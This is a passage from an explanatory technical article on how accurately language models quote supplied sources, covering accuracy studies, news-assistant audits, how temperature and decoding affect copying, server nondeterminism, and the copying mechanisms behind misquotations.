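The new prompt may also have made some models less accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe coverage and verbatim compliance as largely unchanged, which is true of most models. But GPT-4.1 mini's share of claims with an accurate quotation fell from 36.3% to 21.1%, far below its range over the three earlier rounds, and its share of fully supported claims fell from 13.2% to 8.3%. GPT-5 mini's share with an accurate quotation fell from 99.1% to 94.7%. Even Claude Opus 5 had no accurate quotation for about six of the claims it cited.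 A longer quotation gives a model more chances to make a mistake, but one run per model isn't enough to show that this was the cause.

### Quotations from trial abstracts

A study of cancer trials found a similar gap between accurate quotations and sufficient ones. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 trials. The models had to say whether each trial accepted patients with localized cancer, metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread), both or neither, or answer "unclear". In one version they gave only this label, and in the other they added a verbatim quotation from the abstract. Each model did each version three times, at a default temperature of 1.

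The models produced a valid quotation in 83.3% to 91.2% of runs. This range makes them look worse at copying than they were, because it includes runs in which the model answered "unclear" and didn't need to quote anything. The comparison changes when it covers only the quotations that the models actually wrote:

| Model | Runs with a quotation | Runs with a valid quotation | Share of quotations that were valid |
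|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.3% | 83.3% | about 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.8% | 91.2% | about 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.5% | 91.2% | about 96.5% |

Because GPT-5.2 abstained most often, it produced a valid quotation in the smallest share of runs, but the quotations it did write were valid more often than the other models'. Out of 600 runs, GPT-5.2 wrote about six invalid quotations, Gemini 3 Flash about 16 and Claude Opus 4.5 about 20.

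Windisch and colleagues reported only totals for invalid quotations, not a breakdown by type. Some may have been harmless, because the software required each quotation to match one continuous stretch of the abstract exactly, apart from spacing and the outer quotation marks. A different dash was enough to fail a quotation. They acknowledge that the rule may have rejected usable evidence, including quotations that combined several passages.

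Asking for a quotation also made all three models abstain more often. The abstention rate rose from 13.8% to 15.7% of runs for GPT-5.2, from 0.2% to 2.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 3.8% to 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the added abstentions may have been justified, because the researchers had used the full papers to settle the correct labels, and an abstract doesn't always contain enough information. Gemini 3 Flash also produced more output that the software couldn't accept, up from 1.5% to 5.0%.

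Accuracy didn't improve. Scored on the majority answer from three runs, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78.5% correct to 72.5%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 fell by one point and Gemini 3 Flash by two, which could easily be chance. This doesn't refute Anthropic's advice to extract quotations before starting a task, because the required format made the models write the label before the quotation.

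Quotations were again accurate much more often than they were sufficient to support the label. Windisch and colleagues used each of the three models as a judge, showing it only the label and the quotation. GPT-5.2 did best: depending on the judge, 73.8% to 78.8% of its predictions that came with evidence passed. Gemini 3 Flash did worst, at 48.0% to 59.0%. An accurately quoted sentence about patients with metastatic cancer, for example, doesn't establish that the trial excluded everyone else.

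These support figures are weaker evidence than the ones from the guideline test, because the researchers didn't compare the judges with human raters. They describe the ratings as an approximate signal. The ratings still carried some useful information. When the researchers kept only the answers a judge had accepted, Claude Opus 4.5's score for labelling the trials rose from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917, where 1 is perfect. However, a person would have to review all the answers the judge had rejected.

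The models also differed in how consistently they quoted the same evidence. When GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 was run repeatedly on the same abstract, its quotations shared about 90% of their words on average, compared with 66% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash usually gave the same label each time but often quoted different words to justify it. Someone who reruns a question to check an answer may therefore see a different quotation, even if both are accurate.

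### Quotations in news answers

Journalists have found higher error rates in consumer chat assistants, under looser conditions. For an audit published in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them questions about the news, telling them to use BBC articles where possible. Journalists then reviewed the answers. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles had been altered or didn't appear in the article.

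The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, on a larger audit with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers 2,709 answers from the free versions of the same four assistants to a shared set of 30 questions. Journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least often.

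Some of the errors look like paraphrase inside quotation marks. Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, the head of the Unite trade union, as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". In the BBC article it cited, she objected to "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". The meaning is close, but the assistant made an angry remark sound like a formal statement.

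Another of Perplexity's answers changed the meaning of a quotation. The broadcaster ZDF had correctly reported the European Parliament's position that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity's version ended with the claim that the criteria "remain unmet", which turns a statement of principle into a judgment about Türkiye.

Some misquotations may come from other people's summaries of what was said. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as describing US tariffs as a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had actually called them "a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. The journalist who reviewed the answer thought the mistake probably came from those reports.

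The EBU and BBC audit also counted accurate quotes attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT said Volodymyr Zelensky had described a minerals deal as "balanced and fair", but the article it cited correctly attributed the phrase to the Ukrainian minister Yulia Svyrydenko.

These audits reflect everyday use better than the guideline test does, but they are weaker evidence about copying. The journalists asked questions about the news and requested particular sources, but didn't tell the assistants to quote word for word. They also couldn't see what text each assistant had retrieved. When a quotation was wrong, the assistant might have miscopied the article, or it might have retrieved only a short extract or another outlet's version.

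The two audits can't show whether quotations improved during 2025. The 13% in the first audit is a share of quotations, while the 12% in the second is a share of answers that contained at least one quotation. The second figure also leaves out problems that the journalists considered minor. The BBC compared its own results from both rounds and found that significant accuracy problems, which include wrong facts as well as wrong quotations, had fallen from 31% of answers to 25%.

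When the EBU (2025) published the results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, which suggests that no newer round had appeared by then.

### Why there is no single failure rate

These results can't be meaningfully combined into one number because the studies count different things. GPT-5.4 misquoted 2.6% of the time in the guideline test, or about 25 times in 960 quotations. Those quotations appeared in 222 answers, so if each error fell in a different answer, 11% of the answers contained a misquotation. Much of the difference between the 2.6% and the EBU and BBC's 12% could therefore come from counting quotations in one study and answers in the other, rather than from GPT-5.4 being far more reliable.

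Researchers also disagree about what counts as a match. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026), a paper on very small models, labels a quotation "exact" if it is at least 80% similar to a source passage. If the passage is the tenant sentence and the assistant drops "written", the altered sentence scores about 97% and counts as exact, although Zhang and colleagues and Windisch and colleagues would both have failed it. Because the rule compares the quotation with the whole passage, it also counts a perfect quotation as inaccurate when the quotation is less than a third as long as the passage.

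The tasks differ just as much. Copying one sentence from a short abstract is easier than answering a clinical question and finding evidence for every claim, and a news assistant has to search for its sources first. Exact-copying benchmarks are narrower still, because the model only has to reproduce supplied text, not answer a question about it. Claude Opus 4.5 got about 3.5% of its quotations wrong in the abstract test, and Claude Opus 5 got none wrong in the guideline test. The newer model may well be better at quoting, but the two studies used different documents, instructions and matching rules, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to the model.

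Even within one study, an average can be misleading. The fourteen models in the guideline test have a mean verbatim compliance of about 93%, but eleven of them scored between 94.5% and 100%, and the other three scored below 79%. Adding another weak model would lower the average but give users of Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash no new information about the model they use.

Results also go out of date quickly. The EBU and BBC collected their answers in May and June 2025, when the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The guideline test used much newer models, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released others since.

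## Why does a low temperature not prevent misquotation?

A low temperature makes the model more likely to write the highest-scoring next word, which helps it quote accurately when that word is the one in the source. When a different word scores higher, a low temperature makes a misquotation more likely.

The usual advice overstates what a low temperature does. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico notes that most documentation presents temperature as a dial between precision and creativity, with low values for factual tasks. Cohere's *Temperature*, a guide from a company that sells language models to businesses, recommends values below 1 for tasks with a correct answer, such as question answering, and warns that a high temperature means less grounding. A verbatim quotation has only one correct wording, so it looks like an ideal case for a low temperature.

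### One word at different temperatures

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With temperature included, it is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The program divides each logit by T, applies exp, and divides the result by the total for the whole vocabulary so the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by zero is impossible, so software treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

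In the lease example, the assistant has opened the quotation and written "The tenant". Suppose that only "must", with a logit of 5.3, and "shall", the lease's word, with a logit of 5.0, have a realistic chance of coming next. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the total, so the odds of "must" against "shall" are exp(0.3 / T). At temperature 1 the odds are about 1.35 to 1, so the wrong word has a 57% chance. They rise to exp(1.5), or about 4.5 to 1, at 0.2 and to exp(3), or about 20 to 1, at 0.1. The table also shows the results with the two logits swapped.

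| Temperature | Chance of "must" if "must" leads by 0.3 | Chance of "must" if "shall" leads by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% |

If the model ranks "must" above the lease's "shall", lowering the temperature turns a likely error into a certain one. If it ranks "shall" first, lowering the temperature removes an error that would otherwise occur in more than four out of ten attempts. Temperature can't reverse the order of the logits, so it affects how much the output varies around the model's first choice but not whether that choice matches the lease.

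A whole quotation usually mixes easy words with a few hard ones. Suppose that the lease's word leads its only serious rival by 4 at each of the twenty words in the tenant sentence (ignoring the punctuation). Then suppose instead that nineteen words still lead by 4 but "shall" trails "must" by 0.3. The chance of a perfect copy is:

| Temperature | All twenty words lead by 4 | Nineteen lead by 4, "shall" trails by 0.3 |
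|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 35% |
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% |

These logits are invented, but with any logits, an exact copy is impossible at temperature 0 if even one of the source's words scores below an alternative. In the last column, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 helps a little because the model becomes more likely to copy the nineteen easy words correctly. Below 0.5, the chance of an exact copy falls because the model becomes less likely to produce the remaining word, and this outweighs the gain on the others. If a model nearly always ranks the source's word first, lowering a high temperature should still reduce misquotations.

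### The best next word and the best sentence

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable sentence. In the example, "must" has a 57% chance and "shall" has a 43% chance. We can assume that "give" has a 95% chance of following "shall" but only a 60% chance of following "must", because "provide" also fits there. "Shall give" then has a probability of about 41%, against 34% for "must give". Greedy decoding still writes "must give", because it picks "must" before scoring the next word.

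Beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and compares them a few words later, could recover "shall give" here. But it ranks sentences by the probability the model assigns them, so it reproduces the lease only where the lease's wording scores highest overall.

A wrong word stays in the context for the rest of the quotation, sometimes with little effect. If the model writes "must", the lease's next word, "give", still fits, and the model can copy the rest of the sentence correctly. If it writes "has", grammar requires "to" next, which the lease doesn't have at that point, so the first error leads to a second. A low temperature doesn't prevent the second error either, because "to" would be the highest-scoring word after "has".

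Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, traced two such slips token by token. (This is a different team from the one that ran the guideline test.) They asked models to copy an exact span from a document at temperature 0. In one case, a model copying a long random key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv". The correct token had scored just below the wrong one. The model copied the characters on either side correctly, but a key with one wrong letter doesn't work.

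In the other case, the model was asked for the whole description of a laboratory procedure in a scientific article but stopped after the first sentence. The source's next sentence began with "Control", and the source's token again scored below the alternative. A single token choice can therefore cut a quotation short, just as it can swap a word. The same would happen in the tenant sentence if a full stop scored slightly higher than the comma after "leaving". Greedy decoding would then drop the exception every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would sometimes keep it.

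### Tests that change the temperature

The same paper contains the most direct test of whether temperature matters for quotation. Zhang, Gao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, copy spans from three kinds of real material: clauses from company contracts, descriptions of methods and evidence from scientific articles, and Python code. Their score, exact match, counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the target. They ran the model once with greedy decoding and six times on each kind of material at a temperature of 0.7.

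| Material | Exact match, greedy decoding | Exact match at 0.7, lowest and highest of six runs |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 16.31% | 16.31% to 17.02% |
| Scientific articles | 77.24% | 75.86% to 76.55% |
| Code | 80.35% | 80.35% to 81.22% |

These differences are tiny. The percentages fit test sets of 141 contract items, 145 article items and 229 code items. If those sizes are right, greedy decoding got 23 contract items right, and the runs at temperature 0.7 got 23 or 24. Greedy decoding was ahead by one or two items on articles, and level or behind by up to two on code. By comparison, rewording the instruction at temperature 0 lowered the article score from 77.24% to 55.86%.

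Under the formula, this can happen because in most of the places where Qwen3-8B copied correctly, the source's token was far more probable than any other, so it remained almost certain to be chosen at a temperature of 0.7. Where another token was more probable, greedy decoding was certain to choose the wrong one, and sampling gave the right token only some chance. A few answers may also have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but the totals can't show changes that cancel out.

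A second experiment in the paper comes close to isolating the effect of temperature. Zhang, Gao and colleagues built a program that uses the source margin to decide whether to accept each copied token. The source margin is the logit of the source's token minus the logit of its strongest rival. When they doubled every margin, as halving the temperature would, the contract score stayed at 16.31%, because doubling a negative margin leaves it negative. Adding 1 to every margin can change which token ranks first, but it raised the contract score only to 17.02%.

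The comparison between greedy decoding and 0.7 has some limits:

- It covers one model with 8 billion parameters, which is far weaker than the best current ones. A stronger model might have fewer tokens that trail a rival, and then random draws would account for more of its remaining errors.
- The runs at 0.7 also filtered out unlikely tokens. Three of the six drew only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, and the other three excluded any token less than 5% as probable as the leader. Under the first filter, a token with at least 90% of the probability is certain to win, just as it is at temperature 0. Unfiltered sampling, or a temperature of 1 or more, could do more damage.
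- The contract task asked for the clauses inside a structured data format, so a formatting mistake counted as a failure even if the model had copied the legal text correctly.

With greedy decoding, more than four-fifths of the contract answers were still wrong, so randomness was not the main problem for this model. The test doesn't rule out that temperature sometimes matters.

Other tests that vary the temperature while a model quotes from supplied text are hard to find. The guideline test and the study of trial abstracts both used default temperatures.

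Sonkar and Baraniuk (2024) report in *Many-Shot Regurgitation (MSR) Prompting* that lower temperatures made verbatim reproduction more likely in a related task. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 most of a Wikipedia article or textbook passage, had them write the final part, and counted the runs of words that matched the original. The final part was not in the prompt, so a match depended on what the model had memorised in training. The result fits the formula, since a low temperature should help wherever the original wording already scores highest. But it doesn't measure how often the original wording scores highest when the source is in the prompt, and the models are now old.

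A post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, quotes a note in Google's AI Studio that recommends the default temperature of 1.0 for Gemini 3 and warns that lower values may affect its reasoning. The user who posted it strongly disagrees and complains that at 1.0 Gemini 3.1 Pro makes many unrequested changes to code. Such changes are similar to misquotation, so a lower temperature may well have helped this user. But the post is one user's impression and includes no count of errors at either setting.

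### Why temperature 0 may not repeat itself

In theory, greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same request, and Cohere promises in its guide that this happens at a temperature of 0. But Anthropic warns in the reference for one of its software libraries that results won't be fully deterministic even at 0.0, meaning that the same request can get different answers.

At temperature 0, the rule for choosing each token is deterministic, but on a busy server the logits can differ very slightly between two identical requests.

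*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains where the differences come from.

The order in which a computer adds these numbers can change the total, because it stores them in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, so the errors are much smaller, but Thinking Machines added up one list of eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different results.

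A logit is the result of a very large number of additions, and changing their order can change its last digits. The operations that a language model normally uses to produce text combine their partial results in a fixed order, even though the graphics chips that run most models divide the work among many cores that finish in an unpredictable order. When Thinking Machines ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical down to the last bit. A popular explanation holds that the order changes because the chip adds up the cores' results as they arrive. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows language models closely, had believed this too, but found the study's case against it convincing.

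The order of the additions depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. Servers combine requests from different users because this is faster. With a large batch, each core can compute one request's entire sum. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial sums at the end. This changes the order of the additions, so the rounding comes out differently.

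A user can't see or control how many other people are sending requests at the same time. Two identical requests may therefore be processed in batches of different sizes and produce slightly different logits. Other users' requests change only how the software divides up the arithmetic, and none of their text is mixed into the answer.

This usually has no visible effect, because a change in the last digits of a logit alters which token scores highest only when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a much larger relative of Qwen3-8B, at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

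All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 of the answers and "New York City" in the other eight. Later near-ties split the answers further. Both versions of the birthplace are correct, but in a quotation, a near-tie between "shall" and "must" would lead the model to quote the source exactly on some requests and misquote it on others.

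The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order for every batch size. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip) to be batch-invariant, meaning one request's result doesn't depend on how many others are in the batch. They had to do this for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens).

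Attention was the hardest operation to make consistent, because software often splits its sums into as many pieces as it takes to keep the chip busy. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces. Its kernel always splits 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 in one situation and a different division in another.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. In a separate test in which Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000 short answers, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with better attention code took 42. Thinking Machines had put little effort into speeding up the deterministic software, so a polished version would probably be faster.

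Results from 2026 give some idea of how much small numerical differences affect exact copying. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, its contract and article scores were the same as in their standard setup. Its code score was 80.79% in one and 79.91% in the other, compared with 80.35% originally, a difference of about one item either way. On the random keys it scored 68.40% and 69.20%, up from 67.20%. These results compare different programs, not repeated runs of one program, so they don't measure the batch effect itself. But changing the software affected the code score about as little as raising the temperature to 0.7 did.

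Some services also let developers set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Using the same seed makes repeated answers more alike at temperatures above 0, but it doesn't control the rounding. Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to return the same response for the same seed. Cohere says the same seed will produce the same tokens, but warns that updates to the model may invalidate the seed.

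### The same wrong quotation every time

Batch-invariant kernels make an answer repeatable, but they don't make it correct. Repeatability helps people investigate faults, and developers often require it of ordinary software. However, if the source says "shall" and the model scores "must" 0.3 higher, a deterministic system writes "must" on every request.

This can mislead a user who checks a quotation by asking again. At a high temperature, the two answers may disagree, which warns the user of a possible error. At temperature 0, the second answer is likely to repeat the first, but this isn't evidence that the words are in the lease, because both answers come from the same logits. If the answers do differ at temperature 0, the likely cause is a near-tie between tokens, and the passage where they differ is worth checking against the source.

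A little randomness can even help if software checks each quotation against the document. Suppose "must" leads by 0.3 and every other word is certain to be copied correctly. At temperature 1, each attempt has a 43% chance of getting "shall", so five independent attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one exact copy. At temperature 0.1, five attempts have a 22% chance. With deterministic greedy decoding, the chance is zero no matter how many times the software tries. Without the check, the user can't tell which of the five quotations is exact.

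### Models without a temperature setting

Ordinary chat apps such as ChatGPT don't show users a temperature setting. Developers have traditionally been able to set it through a provider's programming interface, but on many current models they no longer can.

Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's Opus models, including Claude Opus 5, return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything other than the default. Anthropic recommends steering the model through the prompt instead, and adds that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave the setting out for Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer and more capable.

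Developers can set the temperature of an OpenAI model only when it doesn't reason before answering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature from a request unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", so developers can set their temperature by turning reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so their temperature can't be changed.

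Google also lists temperature among the outdated settings that developers must remove when they move to its newer Flash and Flash-Lite models. But according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, this model ignores a custom temperature without returning an error. A developer who sets it to 0 for a tool that quotes leases could therefore wrongly assume that the answers come from greedy decoding.

Quotations don't necessarily get worse when users can't lower the temperature. Claude Opus 5 scored perfectly on copying in the guideline test at its default temperature, the only one it accepts.

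## How do models copy text, and where do they slip?

To quote accurately, a model has to give the source's next word the highest logit at every step. It does this largely by matching the last few words it has written to the same words in the source, then raising the logit of the word that follows them there. This works well on ordinary prose. The errors researchers have traced tend to occur where the source repeats the same words or where the quotation should end.

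### Copying by matching recent words

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which compare the current token with earlier ones and bring in information from the best matches. Some pairs of heads work together to continue a phrase that has already appeared. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes these pairs in open models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

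Suppose the lease is in the prompt and the assistant has written "The tenant". If each word is one token, the pair works like this:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds to every position a record of the token just before it. At "shall" in the lease, it records "tenant".
2. An induction head, in a later layer, searches those records for the current token, "tenant". It finds the match at "shall" and raises the logit of "shall".

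Once the program has picked "shall", the same two steps lead to "give", and so on through the sentence. Neither step depends on what the sentence means or on how much of it the model has already copied.

Veitsman and colleagues tested whether models rely on induction heads by disabling them while the models copied strings with no repeated tokens. Copying accuracy collapsed, and in models with extra training on the task it fell to zero, whereas disabling heads that retrieve the preceding token made no difference. Induction heads are therefore essential for the simplest kind of copying, but the experiment can't show what else a model uses to copy from a long document.

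Matching is reliable only if the recent words occur once in the source. Suppose clause 9 of the lease reads, "The tenant shall give the landlord written notice of any damage." Its first eight words also begin the tenant sentence in clause 14. The next word is "of" in clause 9 and "at" in clause 14, so an induction head can raise the scores of both. The model needs other information to choose correctly, such as the user's question about leaving. If it chooses "of", the assistant will quote the wrong clause word for word. If two sentences begin differently but share a phrase in the middle, the same mistake joins the start of one to the end of the other.

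Contracts are full of phrases like these, because lawyers reuse wording that has worked before.

### Copying by position

A model could avoid the ambiguity by tracking its position in the quotation. To write the twelfth word, it would retrieve the twelfth word of the source span. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder for a transformer than it sounds.

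Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which represents position through the distance between tokens. RoPE makes it easy to retrieve a token from a fixed distance back, but in copying, the distance depends on the length of the source. If a model repeats a 20-token string after a three-token separator, the next token to copy is always 22 places back. For a 500-token string, the distance is 502.

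Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single layer and an encoding of this type can't copy every string of 0s and 1s up to five digits long. Two layers are enough, and large models have dozens, so in principle they could copy by position. Wen and colleagues suspect that in training these models instead learn to copy partly by position and partly by matching.

They looked for this mixture in a tiny two-layer model trained to copy strings of up to 100 digits. Some of its attention went to the markers around the string, which help establish position, and some followed the pattern of an induction head. In a failed copy, the final layer drew on the correct digit but also on wrong digits nearby, at regular intervals.

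### Frontier models and repetitive strings

If large models use the same mixture, they should do worse as strings get longer and more repetitive. In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. They built one set of strings by starting with a single digit and repeatedly joining two copies of the string with a random digit between them, so "0" might become "010" and then "0100010". Another set used only the letters a and b, with 95% a's. In a more practical task, the models had to turn 200 to 500 readings from a simulated oscillation into a Python list. A single wrong item made the whole answer wrong.

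All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings. Their accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%.

A further experiment separated repetition from length. Every string had 1,000 letters, made by repeating a block of four to ten letters and then randomly changing some of the letters. All three models tested (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus) copied less accurately when these changes left more blocks intact. Since the length was constant, this is good evidence that repetition itself makes copying harder.

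Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Copying Under Repetition*. They gave four models, again including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, strings of 30 to 3,000 letters to copy. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on long strings made up of runs of repeated letters or of a single letter repeated throughout.

When a model copies a string of 300 b's, the next letter is always "b", so the only difficulty is when to stop. Qwen3.5's answers to 300-letter strings of a single repeated letter include one that ran too long, one that stopped early and one that was empty. Across all lengths, it returned nothing for 69 of the 250 single-letter strings and 43 of the 250 made of long runs, but it always returned something for random letters.

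Guo and colleagues also proved that in some transformers, once a run of "b"s is long enough, rounding leaves the logits unchanged when another "b" is added. A model that has copied every letter correctly then keeps writing "b". The proof doesn't cover RoPE, but small RoPE models trained on the task had similar trouble. On strings of nearly 2,000 letters, about the longest in their training, these models copied 97% of the random strings but only 26% of those that repeated a single letter.

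Both teams then built models that represent position differently. Wen and colleagues changed the position encoding in a 1.4-billion-parameter model and trained it to copy. At the longest setting they tested, it copied 87% of the strings built by repeated doubling, while an otherwise identical RoPE model copied none. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove that the large commercial models fail for the same reason.

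### How far artificial strings bear on prose

Veitsman and colleagues had models copy randomized paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as filler. This text falls somewhere between random letters and prose, and each paragraph was about 500 tokens long. They examined only the answers that were close to the right length, because readers are most likely to miss errors in those. Almost all the errors started at ambiguous tokens, meaning tokens that were followed by different tokens at different places in the source. Some errors were brief, but others grew into long insertions from which the model never recovered.

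This is what we would expect from an induction head, though chance could explain part of it. Lorem Ipsum has a small vocabulary, so many of its tokens are ambiguous to begin with.

The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly. Those passages must also have contained ambiguous tokens, since "the" has many continuations in almost any English text. In ordinary prose, the earlier words and the sense of the sentence usually seem to determine which continuation is correct.

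The artificial strings are better evidence of how copying fails than of how often it fails in a lease, because they are far more repetitive than any lease. A 1,000-letter string built from a four-letter block contains 250 near-copies of that block. The closest everyday cases are tables with many identical cells, long lists of readings, and contract schedules whose entries differ only in a name or a date.

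When a model copies prose, the wrong word can also be a plausible one. In the tenant sentence, "must" fits as well as the correct word, "shall". Random letters lack such alternatives, so copying tests that use them don't measure how often a model makes this kind of substitution.

### A test on contracts, articles and code

*When Copying Is Hard*, the source of the temperature comparison in the previous section, uses mostly real documents. Zhang, Gao and colleagues set four tasks:

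- **Contracts:** Extract several named clauses from a company contract and return them in JSON, a format with labelled fields. The headings, line breaks and indentation must survive.
- **Scientific articles:** Copy the passage that begins with a given sentence and contains a requested detail, such as a laboratory procedure.
- **Code:** Briefly explain a block of Python, then copy it from a given first line to the matching closing line.
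- **Random strings:** Copy an entire made-up encryption key, including its line breaks.

The table shows the share of exact matches, ignoring a few differences in spacing, before any special training or added software.

| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 68.3% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 77.2% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.2% | 41.4% | 96.1% | 42.8% |
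| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.3% | 80.0% | 65.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.8% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.03% | 77.2% | 97.4% | 99.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is by far the most capable of these models. It copied 248 of the 250 random keys perfectly, even though they were long and meaningless, but it got only 79 of the 141 contract items right. So copying characters can't have been its main difficulty with contracts.

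The article scores also suggest that miscopied words did not cause most of the failures on articles. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-8B each got 112 of 145 right, although Qwen3-8B failed on a third of the random keys. DeepSeek-V4-Pro should otherwise have scored much higher than Qwen3-8B.

### Disagreement over where a passage ends

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best on random strings, where it had to copy the whole text, and on code, where the instruction gave both ends of the block. It did worse on articles, where the instruction gave only the beginning.

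Zhang, Gao and colleagues print one article item in full. In it, the model is given the first sentence of a passage and told to provide the DNA sequencing procedure it describes. The reference answer has three sentences, and the last names the software used to analyse the results. One could reasonably read the procedure as ending after the second sentence, so a model could copy the first two sentences perfectly and still fail.

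In the same item, the article's first sentence ends with the citation number "[33]", which the reference answer leaves out. If the test file matches the printed example, a model that copied the source exactly would have failed.

In the printed contract item, by contrast, a stray document number, "201380721_5", interrupts one of the clauses, and the reference answer keeps it. A model that removed the number would fail under the strict score, which is fair because the model would have corrected the source without saying so.

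That contract item also asks for four clauses at once, and an error in any of them makes the whole answer wrong. If every item had four clauses and the errors were independent, a model could get 86.5% of the clauses right but answer only 56% of the items correctly. Mistakes in the JSON format would lower the score further.

The wording of the instruction mattered too. Qwen3-8B copied 80% of the code blocks under the original instruction, 71% under one rewording and 90% under another. The model and the code were the same each time, so the differences probably came from how the model interpreted the request.

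Quoting correctly depends heavily on knowing where to stop. A simple program in the study found the longest match between the answer so far and the source, then copied the text that followed it in the source. The program couldn't substitute a synonym, but it matched only 12% of the article answers and none of the contract answers because it had no reliable way to tell where the passage ended.

Some of the failures behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 56.03% may be miscopied words, and others may be disagreements about boundaries or faults in formatting. The published scores don't separate them, so the result doesn't show that the model changes the wording of 44% of the clauses it copies.

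### The source margin

To examine individual errors, Zhang, Gao and colleagues used the source margin, which is the logit of the source's next token minus the highest logit of any other token. With greedy decoding, the model copies the source's token when the margin is positive and writes a different token when it is negative.

Inside a quotation, the margin should be positive. Just after the last word it should be negative, because the source carries on but the quotation should stop. With invented margins, the tenant sentence could go wrong in three places:

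| The model has just written | It should | Source margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The tenant" | Copy "shall" | −0.3 | Swapped word: it writes "must" |
| "before leaving" | Copy the comma | −0.2 | Truncation: it writes a full stop and closes the quotation |
| "the building is unsafe." | Close the quotation | +0.2 | Overrun: it copies "The landlord" from the next sentence |

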